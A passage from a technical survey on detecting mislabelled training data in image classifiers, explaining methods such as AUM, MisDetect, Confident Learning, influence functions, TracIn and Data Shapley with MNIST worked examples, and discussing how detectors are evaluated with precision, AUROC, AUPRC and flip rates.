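$$S_i = L\big(\log \bar p_i, \tilde y_i\big), \quad\text{where}\quad \bar p_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{t=1}^{E}\operatorname{softmax}\big(z_i^{[t]}\big).$$

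In an invented example, a training set contains two images of a 4. One is clear but mislabelled "9", and the network memorises it in the fourth epoch. The other is untidy but correctly labelled, and the network takes a while to learn it.

| Probability | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 4 labelled "9": "4" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Clear 4 labelled "9": "9" | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
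| Untidy 4 labelled "4": "4" | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Untidy 4 labelled "4": "9" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

These probabilities give the following scores, with the mislabeled image's score first in each cell:

| Measure | Last epoch | Mean | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 / 0.03 | 1.26 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.42 |
| Logit margin | −3.17 / −3.88 | 0.17 / −1.40 | 0.28 / −0.99 |
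| Prediction disagreement | 0 / 0 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 1 / 0 |

By the last epoch, the two images are almost indistinguishable. Averaging across epochs includes the earlier ones, when the network still classified the first image as a 4.

Averaging margins has its own weakness. Margins have no limit, so one epoch can shift the average a lot. If the network had memorised the wrong label more firmly, with a margin of −8 in the fourth epoch, the mean margin would fall from 0.17 to −1.04, not far from the untidy 4's −1.40. The mean-probability margin would fall only from 0.28 to 0.24, because a probability can't exceed 1 however large the logits become. Pickler and colleagues proposed combining mean probability with the logit margin, and the combination ranked near the top in most of their tests.

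Another approach, Late Stopping, counts the epochs until the network first predicts the assigned label, which gives 4 for the mislabeled image and 2 for the untidy one. The score depends only on that first prediction, so if the network had by chance predicted "9" for the mislabeled image in epoch 1, its score would have dropped from 4 to 1.

Most of the well-known detectors fit into this scheme:

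| Detector | Scored by | Disagreement | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss selection | Network that trained on the image | Cross-entropy | Latest epoch |
| MisDetect, first stage | Network that trained on the image | Cross-entropy | Latest epoch, early in training |
| AUM | Network that trained on the image | Logit margin | Mean |
| Dataset Cartography | Network that trained on the image | Probability of the assigned class | Mean probability |
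| Pickler and colleagues' proposal | Network that trained on the image | Logit margin | Mean probability |
| Confident Learning | Usually a held-out network | Probabilities, compared with a threshold per class | One chosen epoch |

*Small-loss selection* treats the images with the lowest current loss as correctly labelled. Han and colleagues used it in Co-teaching, which trains two networks at once. In each small batch, each network picks the low-loss images that the other learns from. They designed Co-teaching to train a good classifier despite wrong labels, but the same losses can also be used to score how suspect each label is.

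*Dataset Cartography* averages the probability that the network gives the assigned class over all epochs and treats a low average as a sign of a wrong label. The clear 4 averages 0.40 and the untidy one 0.66. The negative logarithm of each average is the mean-probability cross-entropy in the table above, so both measures rank the images the same way.

### AUM and its deliberately wrong labels

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, average the margin over epochs and call the result the *area under the margin* (AUM). They subtract in the opposite order, the largest other logit from the assigned class's logit, so a low AUM suggests a wrong label.

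According to Pleiss and colleagues, two opposing effects shape a mislabeled image's logits. Its own gradient raises the logit of the wrong class, while the gradients of similar, correctly labeled images raise that of the true class. The second effect is stronger for most of training because there are more of those similar images. When they plotted the margins of one correctly labeled and one mislabeled CIFAR image, the two curves crossed several times, but their running averages stayed apart after the first few epochs.

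A ranking still needs a cut-off. With 40% of the labels wrong, a threshold of 0 would have worked fairly well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. So Pleiss and colleagues insert images that they know to be wrong and see how those score. On MNIST the procedure would run like this:

1. Pick 60,000/11, or about 5,455, images at random and relabel them as an eleventh class that doesn't exist.
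2. Train a network with eleven outputs until the point where the training schedule first reduces the step size. Stopping there leaves the network little time to memorise wrong labels.
3. Compute the AUM of every image, and find the value that 99% of the fake-class images fall below.
4. Flag every other image whose AUM is no higher than that value.
5. Repeat with a different set of fake-class images, so that the first set also gets a verdict.

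Two half-length runs take about as much compute as one ordinary training run. The fake class is better than random labels from 0 to 9 because a random label might correct a wrong one. Pleiss and colleagues also ranked the original MNIST images, and the lowest-scoring digits looked mislabeled or ambiguous.

The cut-off works less well when the flips are concentrated. Suppose pair flipping has relabelled 40% of the 4s as "5", and the network can't yet tell individual 4s apart. It gives each 4 a probability of about 0.55 for "4", 0.36 for "5" and 0.09 for the fake class. With AUM's sign convention, the margin is about −0.4 for a 4 labelled "5" and −1.8 for a 4 labelled with the fake class, so a cut-off near −1.8 would miss the wrong labels. In experiments with this kind of flipping, Pleiss and colleagues found that recall was still high at a flip rate of 20% but dropped at 30% and 40%.

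In this example, however, the correct labels have a margin of about +0.4, so they still rank above the wrong ones. A defender who rechecked the lowest-scoring images would do better than one who relied on the threshold. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that fake labels designed for this kind of noise might also give a better threshold.

### MisDetect

AUM flags images once, at the end of a run, while MisDetect, by Deng and colleagues, removes suspect images during training so that they have less effect on the rest of it. MisDetect trains the network for a few epochs, perhaps three, and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the losses. It treats images with a loss above $\mu + \sigma$ as suspect and adds those below $\mu - \sigma$ to a pool of images presumed clean. It then checks the suspect images, removes the worst from the training set and repeats the process.

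The cut-offs require no tuning, but they don't suit every distribution of losses. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, every correct label has a loss of 0.2 and every wrong one a loss of 3. The mean is then 0.76 and the standard deviation 1.12. The upper cut-off of 1.88 separates the two groups, but the lower one is −0.36, and since a loss can't be negative, no image would enter the clean pool. Real losses are more spread out, particularly early in training, which is presumably why the rule works in practice.

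To avoid flagging images that are merely difficult, MisDetect trains a model on the clean pool and estimates how far the model's weights would shift if a suspect image joined the pool. It treats a large shift as evidence that the label is wrong. This check isn't fully independent of the loss, because the gradient that produces the shift is usually large when the loss is large. A correctly labeled 7 in a style missing from the clean pool could fail both the loss test and the weight-shift test.

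Deng and colleagues use the *entropy* of the losses to decide when MisDetect should stop. Entropy is high when all images have similar losses and low when a few images account for most of the total. It falls while the network fits the correct labels, because images with wrong labels then account for a growing share of the loss. It rises again when the network starts to memorise the wrong labels, and MisDetect stops after three successive epochs of rising entropy.

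Many images will still not be classified as mislabeled or clean by then. MisDetect trains a second model to classify them, using the removed suspects as examples of wrong labels and the clean pool as examples of right ones. For each image, the model receives its features, early losses and label, the same information about its nearest neighbours, and any classifications already made for those neighbours. This final step combines a network's training record with the neighbour comparisons of the previous section.

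### Confident Learning step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) first estimates how many labels of each class are wrong and what the correct classes are. It then flags about that many images, instead of scoring each image and looking for a cut-off.

Suppose a defender has 1,000 images labelled "4", 1,000 labelled "7" and 1,000 labelled "9", and some of the labels are wrong.

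**Held-out probabilities.** The defender trains networks by cross-validation and, for each image, records three probabilities from the network that didn't train on it. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

**A threshold for each class.** The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability of class $j$ among the images labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,\tilde y_i = j} \hat p_{i,j},$$

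where $n_j$ is the number of those images. Let the thresholds be 0.80 for "4", 0.90 for "7" and 0.70 for "9". The one for "9" might be low because many of the images labelled "9" are really other digits. If 78% of them are true 9s with an average probability of 0.85 and the rest average 0.15, the threshold comes to about 0.70.

An image enters the count matrix as a confident member of class $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. An image labelled "9" with a probability of 0.82 for "4" is a confident 4, so it goes in the cell for label "9" and true class 4. One with a probability of 0.75 for "4" falls below that class's threshold and is left out unless it reaches another. An image labelled "4" with a probability of 0.72 for "9" is counted because the threshold for "9" is lower. An image that passed more than one threshold would go to the class with the highest probability, but that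 can't happen here because any two of these thresholds add up to more than 1.

The counts might be:

| Label | Confident 4 | Confident 7 | Confident 9 | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 720 | 8 | 72 | 800 |
| "7" | 9 | 873 | 18 | 900 |
| "9" | 150 | 15 | 585 | 750 |

The cells off the diagonal hold 272 probable errors.

**Calibration.** The matrix leaves out 550 images that passed no threshold. Confident Learning assumes that they divide up like the others with the same label, so it scales every row to the true number of images with that label:

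| Label | Estimated 4s | Estimated 7s | Estimated 9s | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 900 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| "7" | 10 | 970 | 20 | 30 |
| "9" | 200 | 20 | 780 | 220 |

The estimate is now 350 wrong labels, a flip rate of 11.7%. In the first column, about 1,110 images are really 4s, and 200 of them (18%) are labelled "9". A defender could learn from this that something is relabelling 4s as 9s, which no list of suspicious images would show directly.

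The defender can now choose which images to flag in several ways. The simplest is to take the 272 images in the off-diagonal cells of the first matrix. *Pruning by class* takes the images with the lowest probability for their own label, 100 from those labelled "4", 30 from those labelled "7" and 220 from those labelled "9". *Pruning by noise rate* works cell by cell. For the cell of 200 suspected 4s labelled "9", it takes the 200 images labelled "9" whose probability of "4" most exceeds that of "9". The same image can be picked for more than one cell, so this rule may flag fewer than 350 images in total.

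### How well do the thresholds work?

A simpler rule would flag every image whose most probable class differs from its label. Northcutt and colleagues prefer thresholds because a network may assign higher probabilities to some classes than to others. If it gives nearly every image a high probability of being a "7", the average for "7" rises too, so an image needs a higher probability to count as a confident 7.

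Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, show what can go wrong without such a correction. They made an artificial dataset with 10% of the points in one class and 90% in the other, and five wrong labels in each. A detector based on raw confidence gave its lowest trust scores to the small class, because the model was less confident about all of that class's points. After the researchers adjusted the model's probabilities to match how often it was right, the detector flagged points from both classes. Their larger tests used tables and text rather than images. Targeted flipping on MNIST also makes classes unequal, but much less so, with 4,800 images in one class and 7,200 in the other.

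Confident Learning also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an image's true class. Symmetric, pair and targeted random flips satisfy this assumption, but FLIP and furthest-first flipping don't, because their attackers choose particular images. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others even if the model's predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, but the proof relies on the same assumption.

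They also found several label errors in the original MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports a mismatch between the errors that Confident Learning estimated and those that people recognised. This is a reason to look at an image before changing its label. It doesn't prove that the flagged labels were right, because the study looked for images whose correct label people were unsure about, which may still be labelled correctly.

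Pickler and colleagues also tried Confident Learning with in-sample probabilities. Some versions of the method improved and others got worse, so held-out probabilities seem less essential to it than its designers assumed.

### From a test error back to the training images

All of these methods judge an image by what the network outputs for it. A defender can also start from a test image the classifier gets wrong, such as a 4 misclassified as a 9, and ask which training images are responsible. The direct way is to retrain without each training image in turn and check whether the mistake goes away. On MNIST that would take 60,000 training runs.

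Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older technique from statistics to estimate the answer without retraining. Instead of removing training image $j$, they ask what would happen if it counted slightly more. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights, $L_i$ the loss on image $i$ and $\varepsilon$ the small extra weight. Training would then find

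$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta) + \varepsilon L_j(\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero. At the old weights the gradient of the average loss was also zero, so after a small change $\Delta\theta$ it is approximately $H\Delta\theta$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting $H\Delta\theta + \varepsilon\nabla L_j = 0$ gives

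$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_j.$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on test image $k$ turns the change in weights into a change in that image's loss:

$$I(j,k) = -\nabla L_k^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_j.$$

The formula takes the direction in which training image $j$ moves the weights, stretches it along directions where the loss is flat and the weights can move easily, and compares the result with the direction that would help test image $k$. A positive score means $j$ is harmful, because giving it more weight in training would increase the test error. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks a training example that supports the model's prediction.

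To look for wrong labels, a defender can average each training image's scores over many misclassified test images and recheck the most harmful training images. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) used this method on a two-digit version of MNIST and recovered most of the flipped labels. The method needs test images with trusted labels. Koh and Liang avoided this requirement in their own experiment, which flipped 10% of the labels in a set of spam and ordinary emails. They scored each email by its influence on its own loss. Rechecking emails in order from the highest score down uncovered the flips faster than rechecking them in order from the highest training loss down.

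A training image can contribute to a classifier's mistakes even when its label is correct. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a test image of a 4 that a network trained on the original MNIST misclassified as a 2. The training images that contributed most to the mistake were real 2s that looked like that 4. Deleting them would have removed good data.

### What the approximation costs

The influence formula holds for tiny changes in a training image's weight, but removing an image is a larger change, and removing many is larger still. Suppose a model with one parameter predicts 2, the average of eight 0s and two 10s. For squared error, the formula gives a prediction of 1.2 after removing one of the 10s, when the correct answer is 1.11. For removing both, it gives 0.4, when the correct answer is 0, so the error grows from 0.09 to 0.4. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*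 (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) makes the same point about groups of training images and adds a second-order term that improved the estimates for linear models. The error from removing a group matters for flipped labels because they come in groups, though a defender who only wants to rank images can tolerate some of it.

The Hessian is the other difficulty. It has one row and one column per weight, so for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights it would have about 120 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by calculating only its product with particular vectors, which takes little more computation than gradients do. Jørgensen and colleagues keep only its diagonal for their small MNIST network, and for a ResNet-18 they use only the last layer's weights. They note that other researchers have found Koh and Liang's approximation inaccurate for larger networks. The derivation also assumes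 that training has reached a true minimum, which it usually doesn't in deep networks. Koh and Liang argue that the scores are still informative.

MisDetect checks its suspects using the same mathematics, but without a test image. It computes $\|H^{-1}\nabla L_j\|$ divided by the size of the clean pool, using a model trained only on that pool. Deng and colleagues reason that a suspect has more influence on a model that has never seen it than on one that has already fitted it.

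### TracIn and Data Shapley

*TracIn*, which Pruthi and co-authors introduced in 2020, does without the Hessian. Each time a network trains on image $j$, its weights move by the step size $\eta$ times the negative gradient, which lowers the loss on another image $k$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L_j \cdot \nabla L_k$. TracIn adds up these amounts over a number of saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(j,k) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L_j(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L_k(\theta_t).$$

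A positive value means that training on $j$ helped $k$, the opposite of the sign convention above. The defender has to save the checkpoints and compute a gradient for every image at each checkpoint.

To find wrong labels, TracIn scores each image by its self-influence, the sum of its squared gradient lengths. For the first section's image of a 4, with logits of 6 for "4" and 4 for "9", the last layer's squared gradient is about 48 times as large under the label "9" as under "4". Pruthi and co-authors tested this score by changing the labels of 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, each to the wrong class with the highest probability under a trained model. Ranking the images by self-influence recovered more of the wrong labels than influence functions did.

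*Data Shapley*, published by Ghorbani and Zou in 2019, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. An image's value is the average improvement it brings when it joins a group of other training images, with groups of every size counting equally:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The sum covers every group $S$ that doesn't contain image $i$, and $V(S)$ is the accuracy on trusted test images of a model trained on $S$. A mislabeled image usually lowers accuracy, so its value tends to be low or negative. Averaging over groups also helps when two wrong labels reinforce each other, since removing only one of them from the full dataset might not change accuracy.

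Calculating the exact values for MNIST would mean training a model on every possible subset of its 60,000 training images, and the number of subsets has about 18,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou instead add images in random orders and stop each pass once further images hardly change the accuracy. This still takes a great many training runs. They flipped labels in several small training sets and found that checking the lowest-valued examples first revealed the wrong labels sooner than checking in random order.

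### When the wrong label is learned first

All of these methods except Data Shapley, which measures accuracy directly, work only if the network learns wrong labels later or less firmly than right ones. This includes influence functions and TracIn, because the gradient of a fully memorised image is close to zero.

An attacker can nearly remove that difference with pair flipping, as the arithmetic at the start of this section shows. In the first steps, the rate at which a label's loss falls depends on the label's share among images that look alike to the network, minus 0.1. Under 20% symmetric flipping, this value was 0.70 for the correct label of a 4 and −0.08 for each wrong one. Under 45% pair flipping, it is 0.45 for "4" and 0.35 for "5", so the network learns both almost equally fast.

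An attacker who concentrates the flips can give correctly labelled images higher losses than mislabelled ones. In the earlier example, 1,200 of 2,000 open-topped 4s were relabelled as "9". If the network can distinguish this group from other 4s, the values are 0.50 for "9" and 0.30 for "4", so it learns to call them "9", and the 800 images with correct labels get the high losses. Held-out scoring wouldn't help, because a network that has never seen a particular open-topped 4 would have learned the same rule from the others. A defender who deleted the most suspicious images would then remove correctly labelled 4s and leave the flipped ones in the training set.

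## How are detectors tested and scored?

To measure how well a detector works, an experimenter has to know which labels are wrong, so most tests use labels flipped on purpose.

### Flipping labels and looking for them

On MNIST, the standard experiment goes like this:

1. Treat the labels of all 60,000 training images as correct.
2. Flip some of them by a stated rule, such as symmetric flipping at 20%, and keep a record of the 12,000 changes.
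3. Give the detector the images and the altered labels, but not the record.
4. Compare the detector's ranking, or its list of flagged images, with the record.
5. Repeat with other rules, other flip rates and other random seeds.

The seed determines the random choices, such as which labels to flip and the network's starting weights. *CleanSight*, Fridley's 2026 undergraduate thesis, describes tests of this kind on MNIST, with four attacks, four detectors and seeds set so that others could reproduce the runs. One fixed seed makes a result reproducible, but researchers need several to see how much of the difference between two detectors is due to chance.

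The share of wrong labels can be lower than the stated noise rate, because a label assigned at random may be the correct one. In one of their tests, George and colleagues gave each example a 30% chance of receiving a random label. That makes 27% of the labels wrong with ten classes but only 15% with two, the number in most of their datasets.

Experimenters also tend to use different flip rates for different rules. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) followed earlier work in using 60% for symmetric flipping, 30% for flips to one fixed class, and 10% for "confidence-based" flips, where a model trained on the clean data picks the most plausible wrong label. If a detector has lower precision on the confidence-based flips, the reason could be that they are harder to find or simply that there are fewer of them. (The study also tried other rates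 for these flips.)

### What the experiment leaves out

The trusted labels may also contain errors. If a detector finds one, the scorer counts it as a false alarm because it isn't in the record of flipped labels. This hardly matters on MNIST, but *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten common benchmark datasets. At a rate of 3.3%, a set of 60,000 images would contain 1,980 errors. If an experimenter then flipped 1,200 more labels, a perfect detector would flag about 3,180 images, and its measured precision would be only 38%.

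Random flips also differ from the mistakes people make, so some experimenters use datasets with both a careless and a careful set of labels. Pickler and colleagues included CIFAR-10N, in which people relabelled the CIFAR-10 images, and the part of Clothing1M (a set of clothing pictures from the web) that has verified labels. One clothing class had 1,185 wrong labels and 149 correct ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on it. Experiments with artificial flips usually flip too few labels for wrong ones to outnumber correct ones, so they would not have revealed this failure.

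George and colleagues tested detectors on the same examples with two kinds of label error, random labels and the mistakes of automatic labelling rules, and found no clear correlation between a detector's results on the two. Their data were text and tables, and they judged each detector by the performance of a classifier trained on the filtered data, so the finding may not carry over to image detectors judged by their rankings. It still gives a reason to doubt that a detector's success on random flips predicts its success on other errors.

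With real data, it can also be unclear what counts as an error. If half of all readers would read a handwritten digit as a 4 and the other half as a 9, neither label is plainly wrong. George and colleagues define a label as wrong when its true probability, given the image, falls below some threshold, but nobody knows that probability. In the flipping experiment, this problem doesn't arise because every changed label counts as an error.

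Finally, researchers normally flip labels without regard to the detector, but an attacker might try to evade it. Dey and Islam tested this by giving the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, so that the attacker could choose flips with low suspicion scores. Their attacker chose only which images to relabel and did not search for new labels that would work better while keeping scores low, so a more capable attacker could do more damage than their results indicate.

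### Recall, precision and the flip rate

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the flipped labels on MNIST and wrongly flags 5% of the clean images. With 12,000 flips, it catches 11,400 of them and also flags 2,400 of the 48,000 clean images. Of the 13,800 images it flags, 11,400 are mislabeled, so its precision is 83%.

With 1,200 flips, the same detector catches 1,140 but also flags 2,940 of the 58,800 clean images. Its precision is now 1,140 / 4,080, or 28%. The detector is just as good at telling wrong labels from right ones, but a person rechecking the flagged images would find about 2.6 correct labels for every wrong one.

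In general, if $\epsilon$ is the flip rate, $r$ the recall and $a$ the share of clean images flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\epsilon r}{\epsilon r + (1-\epsilon)\,a}.$$

A precision figure therefore means little without the flip rate. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) reports relatively low precision on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, and attributes this to overlap between mislabeled images and difficult clean ones. That overlap may well be real, but the precision formula alone would account for much of the result. The detector in the MNIST example would have a precision of 50% at a flip rate of 5%, 68% at 10% and 93% at 40%.

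Some studies combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) uses F1 as its main measure of detection. Because F1 includes precision, it also depends on the flip rate. In the MNIST example, F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.43.

### AUROC and AUPRC

Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds. Lowering the threshold traces a curve of recall against the share of clean images flagged, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random mislabeled image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

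Neither axis of the curve depends on how many images are mislabeled. If the two groups of scores keep the same distributions, AUROC stays the same at any flip rate. (In practice it may change anyway, since more wrong labels can distort a class average or a trained network.)

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it depends on the flip rate. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the flip rate, which is 0.20 with 12,000 flips and 0.02 with 1,200.

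In the MNIST example, suppose the scores of clean and mislabeled images follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one threshold gives 95% recall and 5% false alarms.

| | 12,000 flips | 1,200 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 83% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC | 0.97 | 0.84 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.99, if there are 1,200 flips, each mislabeled image ranks below 588 clean ones on average. A defender who can recheck only 1,200 images would therefore spend many of those checks on clean images.

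*Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) cites earlier work arguing that AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when errors are rare. The two measures can rank detectors differently. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, with 3% of the labels flipped and both detectors using the same frozen features, Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC than the trimmed class-average score (0.959 against 0.951) but less than half its AUPRC (0.353 against 0.727). AUROC rises when a mislabeled image moves from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, even though a defender who can check only a few images would never reach it there.

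The segmentation study also reports *lift*, the share of the highest-scoring images that are mislabeled divided by the share mislabeled in the whole dataset. If 90 of the top 100 images are mislabeled, the lift is 4.5 at a flip rate of 20% and 45 at 2%. The defender finds 90 errors in both cases, so lift also has to be reported with the flip rate.

### The share of wrong labels left

Pickler and colleagues use one number that is easier to interpret. They let each detector flag exactly as many images as there are wrong labels, assume that a specialist then corrects every wrong label among them, and measure the share of wrong labels that remains:

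$$\text{share left} = \frac{\text{wrong labels missed}}{\text{all wrong labels}} = 1 - \text{recall}.$$

At this budget, precision equals recall. If 12,000 labels are wrong and the detector flags 12,000 images, it flags one clean image for every wrong label it misses. A result of 6% on MNIST would mean that the detector missed 720 of the 12,000 flipped labels and flagged 720 clean images. After the specialist's corrections, 1.2% of all labels would still be wrong.

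Pickler and colleagues propose a detector that combines mean probability with the logit margin. On CIFAR-10 with pair flipping at 20%, it left 6.12% of the wrong labels in place, a realistic figure for an easy dataset.

They also plot the share of wrong labels left against the budget $b$, the share of images the defender rechecks. At a flip rate of $\epsilon$, a perfect detector leaves $1 - b/\epsilon$ of the wrong labels until $b$ reaches $\epsilon$, and none after that. A random one leaves $1 - b$. With the budget set equal to the flip rate, as in the comparison, random choice would leave 80% of the wrong labels at a flip rate of 20%, but only 50% at a flip rate of 50%. This measure, too, is only comparable between detectors tested at the same flip rate. In the bell-curve example above, the share left would be 9.5% with 12,000 flips and 24% with 1,200.

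Assuming perfect correction is optimistic, since people make mistakes when they recheck labels. Pickler and colleagues argue that these mistakes would affect all detectors proportionally and leave their ranking unchanged, as long as the mistakes don't depend on the detector. They might, if one detector mostly finds clear 4s labelled "9" and another finds scrawls that even the specialist can't read.

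### When the defender doesn't know the flip rate

A real defender doesn't know how many labels were flipped, so Dey and Islam treat flagging exactly that many images only as a diagnostic, for comparison with earlier work. A defender can instead estimate the flip rate, use a fixed threshold, or check as many images as time allows.

Estimates of the flip rate can be far off. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, estimated the rate from a CIFAR-10 network that had already fitted its wrong labels. Their estimates were 54% to 96% of the true rate, while estimates based on the network's predictions or on margins between its features were 0% to 6% of it. If 12,000 MNIST labels were flipped, an estimate at 54% of the true rate would give 6,480 flips. A defender who rechecked only that many images would leave at least 5,520 wrong labels, even if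 the detector ranked every mislabeled image first.

Fixed thresholds cause a different problem, because precision, recall and F1 then depend on each detector's threshold as well as its ranking. For example, ALED's large lead in recall over Confident Learning came mostly from the thresholds the two detectors used. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) did not treat its threshold rule as an essential part of its detector, so it added AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A defender who uses the detector still has to choose one, however.

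How many flips a detector catches also depends on how the removal budget is divided among classes. Dey and Islam tested SPECTRE, a defence that looks for unusual images within each class, using features from the poisoned network. It fits a separate model to each class, so its scores for a "cat" and a "truck" aren't on the same scale. When they removed the 2,728 highest-scoring images overall in the dog-to-cat attack, SPECTRE caught 23% of the flips, and 2,372 of the removed images came from classes with almost no flips. When they removed the same number of images only from those labelled "cat", it caught 81%. A defender wouldn't know which class held the flips, so in their main comparison Dey and Islam remove the same share of every class, as SPECTRE's design intends.

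### Tied scores

With 20 neighbours, the neighbour score has only 21 possible values. When hundreds of images tied at the maximum in Dey and Islam's tests, the computer ranked them by their position in the dataset. This would make the detector look better than it is if the flipped labels were concentrated near the start of the file. Breaking ties at random several times would avoid this problem.

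Ties do harm only when the tied images include both wrong and right labels and the budget runs out partway through them. Suppose 20% of MNIST's labels are flipped symmetrically and every image's neighbours show the same digit as the image itself. About 7,700 of the 12,000 mislabeled images would then get the maximum score, along with almost no clean ones, so the order of the tied images wouldn't matter. The class-average score also produces many ties, but at the low end: about 92% of the images in Dey and Islam's tests scored exactly zero, too low for any sensible budget to reach.

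Ties are a bigger problem for detectors that only give a yes or no for each image. Suppose such a detector flags 10,000 MNIST images, 9,000 of them correctly, but the test requires 12,000 flagged images. The other 2,000 have to come from the 50,000 unflagged images, of which 3,000 have wrong labels. Choosing the 2,000 arbitrarily would find about 120 of those wrong labels.

Pickler and colleagues checked whether this had favoured their own detector, which gives a continuous score. They compared it with four detectors that produce flags or votes, each time flagging as many images as the other detector had. Theirs still left fewer wrong labels in 39 of 40 comparisons.

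In *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation*, Park and Park (2026) tested the effect of coarse scores more directly on photographs of the retina. They repeatedly trained networks by cross-validation and compared a simple count with a continuous score that also used the size of each deviation in the loss. The continuous score did better at every flip rate. It also settled after fewer repetitions, especially when few labels were wrong.

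### Tuning on labels a defender doesn't have

Most detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours or the length of training. An experimenter who knows the true labels can use them to choose these settings, which can make a detector score better than it would in practice. Dey and Islam acknowledge choosing the number of neighbours this way. In the dog-to-cat attack, none of the rules they tried for choosing it without true labels worked well at every budget, and a poor choice could lower AUPRC by about 0.1.

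Pickler and colleagues tuned their classifiers on labels with errors, as a defender would have to. For the artificial flips, however, they had first tuned the classifiers extensively on clean labels, which a defender couldn't do. They also used the true flip rate to choose settings for CTRL, a detector that groups images by how their losses change during training, and they say this is a best case.

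In a separate test, they tuned four detectors on samples with checked labels, using 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set. They conclude that tuning made little difference in most settings. But it sometimes made a large difference. With pair flipping on CIFAR-10, tuning on a 5% sample cut the share of mislabeled images left by the mean cross-entropy detector from 15.9% to 7.5%, while their own detector improved only from 6.1% to 5.2%. A study that tunes a new detector but runs the others on default settings could therefore report a lead that comes mostly from tuning.

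Tuning a detector on wrong labels can mislead. George and colleagues chose what share of examples to remove by measuring a classifier's loss on a validation set with the same errors as the training set. Removing nothing usually appeared best.

When some validation labels are wrong, a better classifier can have a higher cross-entropy loss. With 20% of MNIST validation labels flipped, a classifier that gives the true digit a probability of 0.80 and every other digit 0.022 has an average loss of 0.94. A better classifier, trained after the wrong labels were removed, might give the true digit 0.99. Its average loss on the same validation labels is 1.37, because its loss is much higher on the 20% that are wrong. If all the validation labels were correct, the losses would be 0.22 for the first classifier and 0.01 for the second.

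A clean validation set solves this, but George and colleagues ask why a defender who has one shouldn't train on it directly.

### What benchmarks hold fixed

Goswami and colleagues counted more than 50 papers on the subject, which together used over 40 datasets, 47 classifier designs and different measures of success. This makes results from separate papers hard to compare. Benchmarks are meant to fix this by running several detectors under the same conditions, but not all benchmarks use the same conditions.

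| Benchmark | Kept the same | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Pickler and colleagues | The network for each dataset, and the budget | The scoring method and the kind of error |
| George and colleagues | The features and the choice of base classifiers | The detector, the kind of error and the labels used for tuning |
| Goswami and colleagues | A common set of datasets and classifier designs | The detector, the kind of error and the kind of data |
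| Dey and Islam | The flipped labels, the detector and the measure | The features |

Pickler and colleagues leave out detectors that use frozen encoders, so that no detector benefits from outside data. Their results can show whether the logit margin works better than cross-entropy, but not whether either works better than comparing DINOv2 features. Dey and Islam's main experiment instead runs the same detector on several feature spaces, which measures how much the features contribute, but only for one attack on one dataset.

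Using the same network for every detector doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the network may suit some detectors better than others. George and colleagues trained about 3 million models for their benchmark, but say they couldn't find the best settings for every detector and don't offer a definitive ranking.

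## Which detectors do best in direct comparisons?

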